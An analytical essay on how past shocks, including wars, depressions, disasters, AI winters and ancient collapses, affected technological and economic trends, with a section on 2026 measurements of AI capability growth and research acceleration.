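Computer processor speeds almost stopped rising in the early 2000s because of a physical limit. Intel's chips went from 5 million cycles a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. For most of that time, engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage together, so a faster chip did not get much hotter. By the early 2000s they could not lower the voltage further without wasting current through leaks, and in 2004 Intel canceled a chip planned to run at 4 billion cycles a second. Twenty years later its fastest chips ran briefly at 6.2 billion, while the old trend would have taken them past 600 billion.

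But chip makers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used the extra transistors to build several processors side by side. Computing per dollar kept growing. This fits Kurzweil's account, in which a new method takes over when an old one stops improving as fast.

No faster technology has replaced the subsonic jet in air travel. Airliners went from about 200 miles an hour in the 1930s to nearly 600 with the Boeing 707 in 1958, and today's fly at about the same speed. Letters from Prometheus uses this as an example of stagnation, although Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that only two national airlines flew it. American political decisions reduced the market further. Congress ended funding for a supersonic Boeing rival in 1971, and two years later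 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and both airlines that flew the aircraft retired it in 2003. The crash helped end the service, but the trend toward faster airliners had already ended by then, since manufacturers stopped building Concordes in 1979.

A natural disaster can set back a concentrated industry, as happened with hard disks. Thailand made about 40% of the world's drives when floods covered its factories in October 2011. World shipments fell by more than a quarter in the following months, and the prices of many models doubled. Price per gigabyte took roughly two years to return to its earlier level. Disk costs had been falling by about 44% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, so the price was then still about three times what it would have been if that trend had continued.

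Disk prices then fell more slowly than before the flood. The flood caused a sudden loss, but most of the slowdown that followed was probably due to physical limits and reduced competition. Engineers were already finding it harder to pack data more densely, and mergers left only three manufacturers.

Critics of steady progress cite nuclear power more often than any other case. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Orders had collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

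Costs had also been rising. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of American nuclear electricity varied widely but generally doubled or tripled, and that for several decades experts' cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Builders faced stricter safety rules, longer construction times and high interest rates. Demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants. The causes were therefore commercial and political, but the accident added to them by bringing new safety requirements that delayed reactors still under construction and made them more expensive.

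France faced the same physical constraints and the same oil shock, and responded by building more than 50 reactors over the next 25 years. Japan is a clearer example of an accident that stopped an industry. It shut down all its reactors within about 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and had restarted fewer than half of them by 2025. A technology's survival after an accident seems to depend heavily on how much money and political support it had beforehand.

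### The AI winters

AI has had its own collapses, which researchers call AI winters. Funders lost confidence in both of the main ones, and neither began with a war or a disaster.

The first downturn in AI funding came in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI had not produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and Britain ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress had begun to require military research to serve a direct military purpose. In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency, disappointed with a speech-understanding project at Carnegie Mellon University, canceled a contract there worth $3 million a year.

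AI funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought special computers to run them, called Lisp machines after their programming language. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. The Pentagon cut its AI spending at about the same time, and many expert systems proved expensive to maintain. Japan ended its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

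Computing power per dollar kept rising through both AI winters, even as investment in AI collapsed for years at a time. In the second winter, this rise helped ruin the leading AI hardware firms. This history counts against the step in the optimistic argument that treats AI as part of the computing trend.

Optimists can reasonably reply that research continued on smaller budgets, including work in the 1980s on training neural networks, the method behind today's AI. Neural networks became dominant after 2012, once researchers had enough data and computing to train large ones. If computing was the main obstacle, more money in 1975 or 1988 might not have brought modern AI much closer, though this can't be tested. The AI winters also happened when the field was small, and a loss of confidence today would remove far more money from companies that depend on it.

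### Training compute and the length of tasks

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, doubled about every 20 months before 2010. From 2010 to 2024, the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Computing per dollar grew much more slowly, so most of the increase came from larger budgets and longer training runs. Growth in training compute therefore depends partly on investors' willingness to spend, which collapsed in both AI winters.

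Compute is also a poor measure of what the models can do, because algorithmic progress allows developers to get the same performance with less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times the usual outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, whereas growth of four- to fivefold a year would have produced a 64- to 125-fold increase over three years. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders' charts may be wrong for recent years. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

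METR tries to measure ability directly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR developed its measure because models soon reach top marks on any one test, and scores on the next test are not comparable. METR combined three sets of software and research tasks and rated each task by how long it takes a human expert. The easiest take a second, and some of the hardest take eight hours. METR then estimates the length of task that each model completes successfully half the time.

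The length of tasks that AI models can complete was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours and 49 minutes for a model released in November 2025. That is about 13 doublings in under seven years, or one every six months. The pace has varied. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts it at four months using data from 2024 and 2025, and three months using data from 2025 alone.

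The measure has serious limits. When the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.5's figure drops from nearly five hours to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The Decoder also reports that METR considered the upper end of the model's range, more than 20 hours, probably noise from limited test data. Long tasks are slow and expensive to create, so the models are improving faster than the test can be extended. METR warned in the title of its November 2026 capability update that abilities are "getting harder to measure".

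### The acceleration of 2026

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that AI progress has sped up, though they measure different things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

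The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices in the analysis matter more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), those choices move the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an error in the baseline.

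Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also had reservations because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it considers that share very uncertain. Employees gave far higher estimates. The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the speed of a whole company.

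Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. One year of benchmark data is also too little to rule out chance. If benchmark progress varied as much from year to year as costs did in Farmer and Lafond's technologies, a year at 1.9 times the normal pace would happen by chance about one year in eight. METR's other evidence, such as its interviews and data on how staff use AI, makes chance a less likely explanation.

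The second study, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict a sample of text that they did not see in training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to less than 2.3.

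In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. The early line averages over a very uneven period. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, nearly four years' worth of progress at the average rate for 2022 to 2025. Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, as the blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet OpenAI's models became far more useful in those years, because the company improved the training that follows pretraining and taught its models to reason at length before answering. Progress continued through a different method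 after one stalled, as happened with processor speeds.

The 2026 acceleration may be partly a catch-up. In a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep trend will flatten when the backlog runs out. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It gives most of the credit to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

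The measurement may also be flawed. The sample of text is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which could distort comparisons. Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, but Zvi doubts it. Two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction does not translate evenly into better results.

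Small improvements in prediction can still matter a great deal. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce answers to long-standing questions. Nobody had predicted that this ability would appear at that score. Steady improvement in pretraining can therefore lead to abrupt changes in what AI can do, which makes it hard to predict from the trend alone when transformative AI will arrive.

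All these records are short. The task-length series starts in 2019, OpenAI's perplexity series starts in 2022, and METR's assessment of Anthropic compares one year with the 19 months before it. Together they cover the pandemic, a shortage of computer chips, the fall in technology shares in 2022 and the Iran war of 2026, but not a depression, a war between major powers or the loss of the factories that make advanced chips. Even without such a shock, seven yearly changes are a weak basis for a long forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the true rate of progress accounts for more than half of the squared error in a ten-year projection from seven changes.

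## Statistical studies of wars, depressions and disasters

Economists have estimated yearly output for a few dozen countries back to 1870, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression. Data on AI cover too short a period to include shocks like these. Growth usually resumed within a few years of a disaster, but many countries regained only part of the output they had lost.

### Testing for a return to trend

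To find out whether output returns to its old path, an economist can estimate an equation of this form:

this year's gap = ρ × last year's gap + new shock

The gap is the distance between output and its long-run trend, measured in logarithms. Half of any gap closes in one year if ρ is 0.5, and in six or seven years if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is 1, the gap never closes, and output is a random walk with drift.

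The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller devised the standard test in the 1970s. Economists who use it start by assuming that ρ is 1 and reject that assumption only if their estimate is far lower. The threshold has to be strict because estimates from a short record tend to fall below 1 even when the data follow a true random walk.

In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied the test to 14 yearly series for the American economy, including output, wages and prices. They could not reject a random walk for any series except the unemployment rate.

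But the true ρ could still be 0.9 when the test fails to rule out 1. With a century of yearly data, the test would rule out 1 only about one time in five if the true ρ were 0.9. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined Nelson and Plosser's evidence and found that the tests could not reliably tell the two kinds of series apart.

Simkins points out in *Business cycles, trends, and random walks in macroeconomic time series* that the answer also depends on which trend the economist assumes. In 1989 Pierre Perron allowed the trend to break once, and most of Nelson and Plosser's series then appeared to return to it. On Perron's reading, only the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 had lasting effects. This doesn't help a forecaster much, because nobody can know in advance whether the next shock will break the trend. *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic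 Time Series* suggests that American output has both a permanent and a temporary component, and concludes that existing data cannot accurately show which matters more.

American income per person seems to return to its long-run trend after shocks. Barro and Ursúa (2008) observe in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* that a straight line through the data from before 1914 also fits the data after 1950. The Depression cut output per person by 29%, but the loss had disappeared by 1950. Such a recovery would be unlikely if output followed a random walk, in which shocks have permanent effects. American growth typically varies by about 5 percentage points from year to year, and 40 independent shocks of that size would usually leave output about 30% above or below the old line.

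Still, a random walk would end within 5% of the line about one time in eight, so about four of the 36 countries with good output records should pass the ruler test by luck. Barro and Ursúa found that the United States is almost the only one that passes. Even Canada, which comes close, fails a formal test. Arguments from American charts therefore rely on one of the least typical countries in the data.

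### Economic disasters since 1870

Barro and Ursúa define an economic disaster as a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person, from peak to lowest point. Across 36 countries they found 152 such falls in output. The average fall was 21% and lasted three and a half years. In any normal year, a country had a 3.7% chance, or about 1 in 27, of entering a disaster. Their 2011 update, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, extended the output data to 40 countries.

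The Second World War was the worst of these shocks. It accounts for 25 of the disasters in a slightly larger sample, with an average fall in output per person of 36%. The First World War and the Depression each account for more than 20, with average falls of a little over 20%. During or just after the Second World War, output per person fell by 74% in Germany, 66% in Greece and 50% in Japan. American output boomed during the war, and British output fell only after the fighting ended.

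The same data include some of the best evidence for optimism. In 21 rich countries, output per person grew by an average of 1.45% a year from 1914 to 1947, no slower than the 1.41% of 1870 to 1913. From 1948 to 2006 it grew by 2.9% a year. The fastest growth on record followed the most destructive period on record. Many countries failed the ruler test because they ended up above their old trend line.

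The figure for 1914 to 1947 makes the period look somewhat better than it was. An average of yearly growth rates can miss a loss, since a 50% fall and a 50% rise average to zero but leave an economy a quarter smaller. Output also includes weapons. Consumption per person, which excludes them, grew by 1.1% a year in that period, down from 1.4%.

Some older charts also make the past look smoother than it was. Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman used, assumed that Mexico's output followed a smooth trend from 1910 to 1919, despite a revolution and a civil war. Barro and Ursúa replaced many such guesses.

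A fall from peak to trough doesn't show how much a country later regains. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, separates temporary from permanent losses using a model fitted to more than a century of consumption data from 24 countries. In the average disaster, consumption fell by about 30% over six years and then regained roughly half of that loss, which suggests a permanent loss of about 15%.

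### Losses that economies do not regain

Using data from 190 countries, Cerra and Saxena found in *Growth Dynamics* (2008) that economies do not fully recover from financial crises. Growth returned to its normal rate but did not go above it, so output stayed on a lower path. This is surprising, since a full recovery ought to be easiest after crises that destroy no factories and kill few people. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), Cerra and Saxena put the lasting loss at 5% after a currency crisis, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% after both at once. Updated data from 1974 to 2012 showed permanent losses after ordinary recessions too. These results are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that the economy "snaps back" after every recession.

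Mueller (2012), in *Growth Dynamics*, a published comment on the 2008 study, showed that the way Cerra and Saxena had coded civil wars misrepresented their effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other crisis in the study. Civil wars had originally looked like an exception because the study's graphs showed output recovering quickly and substantially after a civil war began. The political economist Chris Blattman had drawn attention to those graphs.

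The exact percentages are uncertain. Teulings and Zubanov showed in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* that standard estimates of this kind change a lot if the statistical model is slightly wrong.

Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, examined 170 outbreaks of conflict in 194 countries since 1946, comparing each country newly in conflict with countries that were not. Output where the fighting took place fell by about 3% at first and by about 7% within five years, and the loss persisted after ten years. By the same method, financial crises and severe natural disasters usually reduced output less.

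Standard growth theory predicts rapid rebuilding after a war, because an extra machine is worth more where machines are scarce. Balima and colleagues found little sign of rapid rebuilding. Where peace lasted, output recovered gradually, mostly because more people went back to work, while capital and productivity stayed low. Firms struggled to borrow for new equipment. This is discouraging for AI development after a war, because AI depends on costly chips and power stations.

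*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 60 countries going back to 1870. A war of average intensity lowered output by almost 10% in the country where it was fought. Output did not fall in countries that fought only abroad. A failing economy can also start a civil war, so Federle and colleagues repeated the analysis using only wars between states, leaving out six with short-term economic motives. The results hardly changed.

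The last column below uses the delay formula for a level loss and assumes 3% annual growth, so it overstates the delay wherever output later recovers.

| Study | Shock | Loss | Delay at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerra and Saxena | Currency crisis | 5% | 1.7 years |
| Cerra and Saxena | Banking crisis | 10% | 3.6 years |
| Cerra and Saxena | Both at once | 15% | 5.5 years |
| Mueller | Civil war | 18% | 6.7 years |
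| Balima and colleagues | Conflict at home, after five years | 7% | 2.5 years |
| Federle and colleagues | War at home | almost 10% | 3.6 years |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Consumption disaster, after recovery | about 15% | 5.5 years |

For a quantity that doubles every year, even the 18% loss would mean a delay of only 15 weeks. But spending on AI would probably fall further than output, because people and firms postpone large purchases first and data centers are very large purchases. In 28 disasters for which Barro and Ursúa could separate types of spending, total consumption fell by 18% and purchases of durable goods by 40%.

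### Japanese cities after the bombing

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein avoided the weakness of the usual tests by studying a shock whose size they could measure directly, the American bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. The bombers did most of their damage in the last five months of the war, and luck determined some of the targets. For example, the second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because cloud covered Kokura, the original target.

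Davis and Weinstein used data on 303 cities to test whether those that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterwards. People also moved for reasons unrelated to the bombing, so they used only the part of each city's wartime change that they could predict from its deaths and destroyed buildings. They then estimated how much of that change the cities reversed. An estimate of 0 would mean permanent damage, and 1 would mean complete recovery.

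By 1960 the estimated recovery was 1.05, where 1 means full recovery, so cities had recovered fully within 15 years. Adjusting for how fast each city was growing before the war lowers the 1960 estimate to 0.76, but the estimate for 1965 is again about 1. Government reconstruction money contributed little to the recovery, since most regional spending went to rural areas. In a follow-up study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically regained even the same industries it had before.

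This is the strongest evidence of full catch-up after severe physical destruction, but it concerns each city's share of Japan's population, so it cannot show how much Japan as a whole lost. If the bombing had halved every city's population, no share would have changed, and the study would have found no shock.

Most of the people missing from the bombed cities were also still alive. In the cities with casualties, the bombing killed 1% of residents on average, while the loss of housing drove many more away. The atomic bombs immediately killed far higher shares, 21% of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5% in Nagasaki, and these figures probably understate the toll. Both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly, but they could draw new residents, builders and goods from the rest of Japan.

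Germany's experience suggests that conditions after the war matter as much as the damage. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a 2004 study in which bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, while those in East Germany did not.

### Invention in depression and war

Output can fall while technology advances. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that American technology progressed more from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period in the country's history. He estimated that total factor productivity outside farming and government grew by about 2.3% a year in that period, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% from 1948 to 1973. Unemployment was still close to 10% in 1941, and idle capacity lowers measured productivity, so the true gain may have been larger.

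Field attributes much of the progress to new roads, which made trucking efficient, and to industrial laboratories. Manufacturers employed about 11,000 research staff in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940. Firms had begun much of the work in the 1920s, so the Depression did not necessarily cause the progress. But the period shows that research can continue through a collapse in output, at least when firms and governments keep paying for it.

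Field disputes the common view that the Second World War brought about the prosperity that followed. In a 2022 book on the American war economy, he argues that manufacturing productivity fell during the war. Car makers had to learn to build aircraft, materials such as rubber ran short, and the military took scientists away from civilian work. Much of what factories learned about making bombers quickly was of little use once the orders stopped.

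*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) gives a more favorable account of wartime research. From 1940 to 1945 a new federal agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. The contracts funded work on radar, early computing, mass-produced penicillin and much else. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

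Gross and Sampat measured the lasting effect by comparing patents in particular technologies and counties. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in places with many contracts and places with none, but by 1970 those with the most contracts were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In the Massachusetts county at the center of radar research, electronics patenting rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell nearly to its prewar level, and by 1960 had reached ten times that level. Continued government funding helped but does not explain the growth. New firms moved in, and inventors built on one another's work.

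Field's account is compatible with Gross and Sampat's, because Field is concerned with productivity across the economy, while Gross and Sampat show mainly that the war changed what Americans invented and where. American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. That could be because inventors moved into electronics from other fields, and patent counts don't measure total progress. But computing clearly gained from the change, even if the war set back the rest of the economy.

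War can also lower costs by increasing orders. In many industries, costs fall as total production accumulates, but it is hard to tell whether experience lowers costs or low costs attract buyers. The American military bought tanks and aircraft because it needed them, whether or not they had become cheaper. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used these purchases to separate the two effects in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). They attributed about half of the fall in wartime costs to growing experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. If the same split applied to computer chips, a shock that closed the factories would slow progress but not end it, provided that research continued.

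### The slowdown after 1973

A lasting drop in growth followed the oil shock of 1973, even though the shock destroyed no factories. That October, Arab producers cut exports to punish supporters of Israel, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. American output per hour had grown by about 2.8% a year since the late 1940s, but it grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. By 1995 it was roughly a quarter below its earlier trend, a bigger loss than any in the table above.

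Economists still dispute whether the shock was the cause. In a 2004 study, Nordhaus found that the slowdown was greatest in industries that used a lot of energy, such as pipelines and electric utilities. The timing also fits, and productivity growth slowed in Western Europe and Japan at about the same time.

However, energy was a small part of most firms' costs, and productivity growth stayed slow for almost a decade after oil prices fell by about half in 1986. The economist Robert Gordon argues that by about 1970 Americans had already gained most of what they could from electricity, the internal combustion engine and other great inventions. Europe and Japan had meanwhile used up much of the easy growth that came from copying American methods.

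The 1973 oil shock explains why growth slowed suddenly better than it explains why growth stayed slow for so long. If Gordon is right, growth would have slowed anyway, and 1973 is an example of a trend ending on its own. If the shock caused most of the slowdown, a price rise was enough to lower the growth rate for 22 years. Neither interpretation supports the claim that shocks cause only short delays.

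### What a worldwide shock would change

Most of these studies measure damage by comparing countries that suffered a shock with countries that did not, so they miss any loss that all countries share. A war that struck every major economy would leave no unaffected countries for comparison, so the method would fail for the most damaging wars.

Recovery is also faster when other countries are undamaged. Japan and West Germany rebuilt with American aid, bought American machines and sold goods to American customers. Federle and colleagues found that close trading partners of a country at war lost about 2% of output, while distant countries that traded little with it were largely unaffected. Those distant countries could keep producing chips, food and medicine. But a large nuclear war could destroy the United States, Europe and East Asia together, and its effects on climate could ruin harvests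 in countries that were not bombed.

The deaths would also be on a much larger scale. At the sites of wars between states that Federle and colleagues studied, casualties, including wounded and captured soldiers, averaged 3.5% of the local population. Output fell by at least 40% in only 14 of the 152 output disasters since 1870, and American factories were undamaged even when Germany's output had fallen by 74%. The only precedents for losses of that size across the whole world are the collapses of much older societies.

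The records are also thinnest where the damage was worst. Barro and Ursúa left out Malaysia and Singapore because no reliable output figures exist for them under Japanese occupation. Their data also omit China and the Soviet Union, the two countries that lost the most people in the Second World War.

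## Societies that collapsed, and how long recovery took

Even in 1945, Germany had engineers, schools and foreign suppliers, but some older societies lost the people and institutions they needed to rebuild. On the measures archaeologists can reconstruct, Greece after 1200 BCE and western Europe after the Roman peak took roughly four to six centuries to regain their earlier levels.

Part of that delay came from slow population growth. At 0.3% a year, a fairly high rate before modern times, a population takes 231 years to double. Any ancient society that lost half its people therefore needed centuries to replace them, even if nothing else went wrong.

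### Greece after 1200 BCE

Between about 1220 and 1170 BCE, the palace states of Greece and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey collapsed, and Egypt and Assyria began to shrink. Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, considers this worse than the fall of the western Roman Empire. Nobody has firmly established the cause, but most specialists point to a combination of drought, costly wars, raids and refugees, with each failing state adding to the pressure on its neighbors.

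The damage was uneven. Greece and Turkey depended on rain for their crops and suffered most, while Egypt and Mesopotamia irrigated theirs and kept their cities. Athens survived when other Greek centers did not. But the Greeks stopped putting up large stone buildings, and they lost writing. Palace clerks had used a script called Linear B, mostly to keep accounts, and it disappeared with the palaces. More than 400 years later, the Greeks began writing again with an alphabet borrowed from the Phoenicians.

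Population is harder to measure. Murray (2017), in *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, assumes about 15 palace centers of 60 hectares each, with 200 people per hectare, or 180,000 townspeople. With 2.5 country people for each of them, the total is roughly 600,000. For the low point, Murray works backward from an estimate of two million Greeks in the fourth century BCE. If the population grew by 0.3% a year, it was about 330,000 in 1000 BCE and returned to its old level between 800 and 700 BCE.

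The recovery date therefore depends on the assumed growth rate. If the population grew by 0.25% a year, its low point was 440,000 and it recovered around 880 BCE, while at 0.45% the low point was 130,000 and recovery came around 660 BCE. The number of known settlements falls from 296 to 134 and then to 90, which supports a large decline. Some archaeologists deny that many people disappeared, and argue that Greeks scattered into flimsy houses and used pottery that surveyors fail to recognize. Murray replies that they haven't offered a better explanation for how poor the remains are.

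Scholars also disagree about trade. Bronze requires copper and tin, which rarely occur in the same place, and Devereaux thinks broken supply lines helped the collapse spread. But Murray counts 209 imported objects from the last palace period and 111 from the next, when the population had also halved, so imports per person hardly changed. On this evidence, the Greeks still had access to foreign goods, but there were fewer Greeks to buy them.

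### Rome's lead and ships

Roman silver smelters released lead into the air, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland, where each year's snow buried it. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues measured this lead in ice layers they could date to within a year or two (*Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, 2018). Emissions at the height of the Empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in 165 CE, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

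A later study of 13 ice cores found that pollution first exceeded its Roman peak for a sustained period between about 740 and 785, nearly six centuries after the plague began (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2019, *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*). This recovery ended soon after Charlemagne died in 814, when pollution dropped sharply.

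Lead in the Greenland ice records silver mining, which is only one part of an economy. The ice is also more sensitive to mines in northern Europe than to mines in southern Spain. The collapse was regional, too. According to *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*, North America has no equivalent of the Roman peak, and Asian records follow a completely different course.

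Shipwrecks suggest an even longer recovery. *Maritime Archaeology and Ancient Trade in the Mediterranean* (Robinson and Wilson, 2011) charts 1,646 Mediterranean wrecks from before 1500. The number peaks in the first century CE, falls by more than two-thirds in the second, and is tiny between 700 and 1000. In an earlier catalogue of 1,189 wrecks, the number did not return even to its sixth-century level before 1500.

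The wreck record probably undercounts later ships, so it is weak evidence that trade stayed depressed for over a thousand years. Divers usually find an ancient wreck by spotting its cargo on the seabed. Clay jars last for millennia, but shippers later replaced them with wooden barrels, which rot. Divers have also searched little of the North African coast. Pottery found on land shows Tunisian exports spreading across the Mediterranean during the second century, when the number of wrecks was falling. Wrecks with cargoes of stone, which doesn't rot, are most common in the third century.

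The last western emperor lost his throne in 476, three centuries after the lead emissions fell. Rome declined through a long series of plagues, civil wars and invasions, so it is hard to use as a test of what one shock can do.

### Song China

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had printed books, paper money and a large iron industry. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2017) estimates that China's living standards were the highest in the world until the early twelfth century but had fallen behind Italy's by 1300. Invaders from Manchuria took the north in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest of the south in 1279.

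Many people died in China, though nobody knows how many. *Was There a "Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point"?* lists conquest, civil war, famine and epidemics, and describes contradictory views of the period. China had well over 100 million people around 1200, and officials registered only about 60 million in 1393. They missed many people, but the population probably didn't pass its Song peak until the sixteenth century.

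The decline in industry is even less certain. Song officials recorded receiving about 3,300 tons of iron in 1078. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated total output at 114,000 tons, almost 35 times as much, but other scholars dispute his figure. Because the starting point is so uncertain, nobody can say when output recovered.

China did lose some skills. In the 1090s the official Su Song completed an astronomical clock driven by water, one of the most complex machines of its time. The invaders carried it off in 1127, and the court's attempts to build another failed. Printing, farming methods and the system of government survived. Income per person was high again under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), though it is unclear whether it regained the Song level. Broadberry and Guan (2021) revised the Ming figures down by 13.8% on average and the Northern Song figures by only 2.6%. The long fall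 in income came under the next dynasty, the Qing, centuries after the Mongols and during rapid population growth.

### The Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, but the survivors kept most of their skills and institutions. Land and tools were suddenly plentiful, and workers were scarce. The English Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351 but had little success, and by the mid-fifteenth century a laborer's wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague.

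After the Black Death, total output did worse than wages. Lead pollution, a sign of mining activity, fell by half or more. It reached its lowest point in Greenland's ice around 1368, but in the Russian Arctic, where more of the lead came from German mines, it did not start rising again for over a century. Better drainage then let miners reopen flooded workings, and pollution peaked again between 1530 and 1555. England's population did not regain its earlier level until the early seventeenth century, about 270 years after the plague.

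A person could be better off in 1450 than in 1340, even though the Black Death had left Europe with a smaller population and economy. This matters for AI because building a chip factory depends on a society's total resources, and higher wages for survivors don't replace those. But knowledge continued to advance despite the enormous loss of life. Gutenberg developed his printing press around 1450, when Europe's population was still far below its level before the plague.

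Rome's slump lasted longer, even though most estimates put the death rate of the Antonine plague well below that of the Black Death. McConnell and colleagues see the long slump as a sign of low resilience. But Rome also went through civil wars, invasions and a second great plague within about a century of the first, and fourteenth-century Europe had many separate states and mining districts. Both differences could explain Rome's slower recovery, and one comparison can't show which mattered more.

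### Downturns over 30,000 years

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger sample, combining studies of 16 regions over 30,000 years that use radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. More dates from a period suggest more people, or at least more activity. A downturn is a period when the number of dates falls significantly below the expected growth curve. The data contain 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

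If b is the level when a downturn starts, x its lowest level and e the level when it ends, their measure of recovery is:

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 50 and is back at 80 by the end of the downturn, the resilience score is 100/(50 + 20) − 1, or 0.43. A full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median score was 0.64, equivalent to regaining about 78% of the loss. In 86% of cases, activity was still below its starting level when the downturn ended.

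Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups. One possible explanation is that survivors learn from each crisis and pass on what worked, but the study did not test this.

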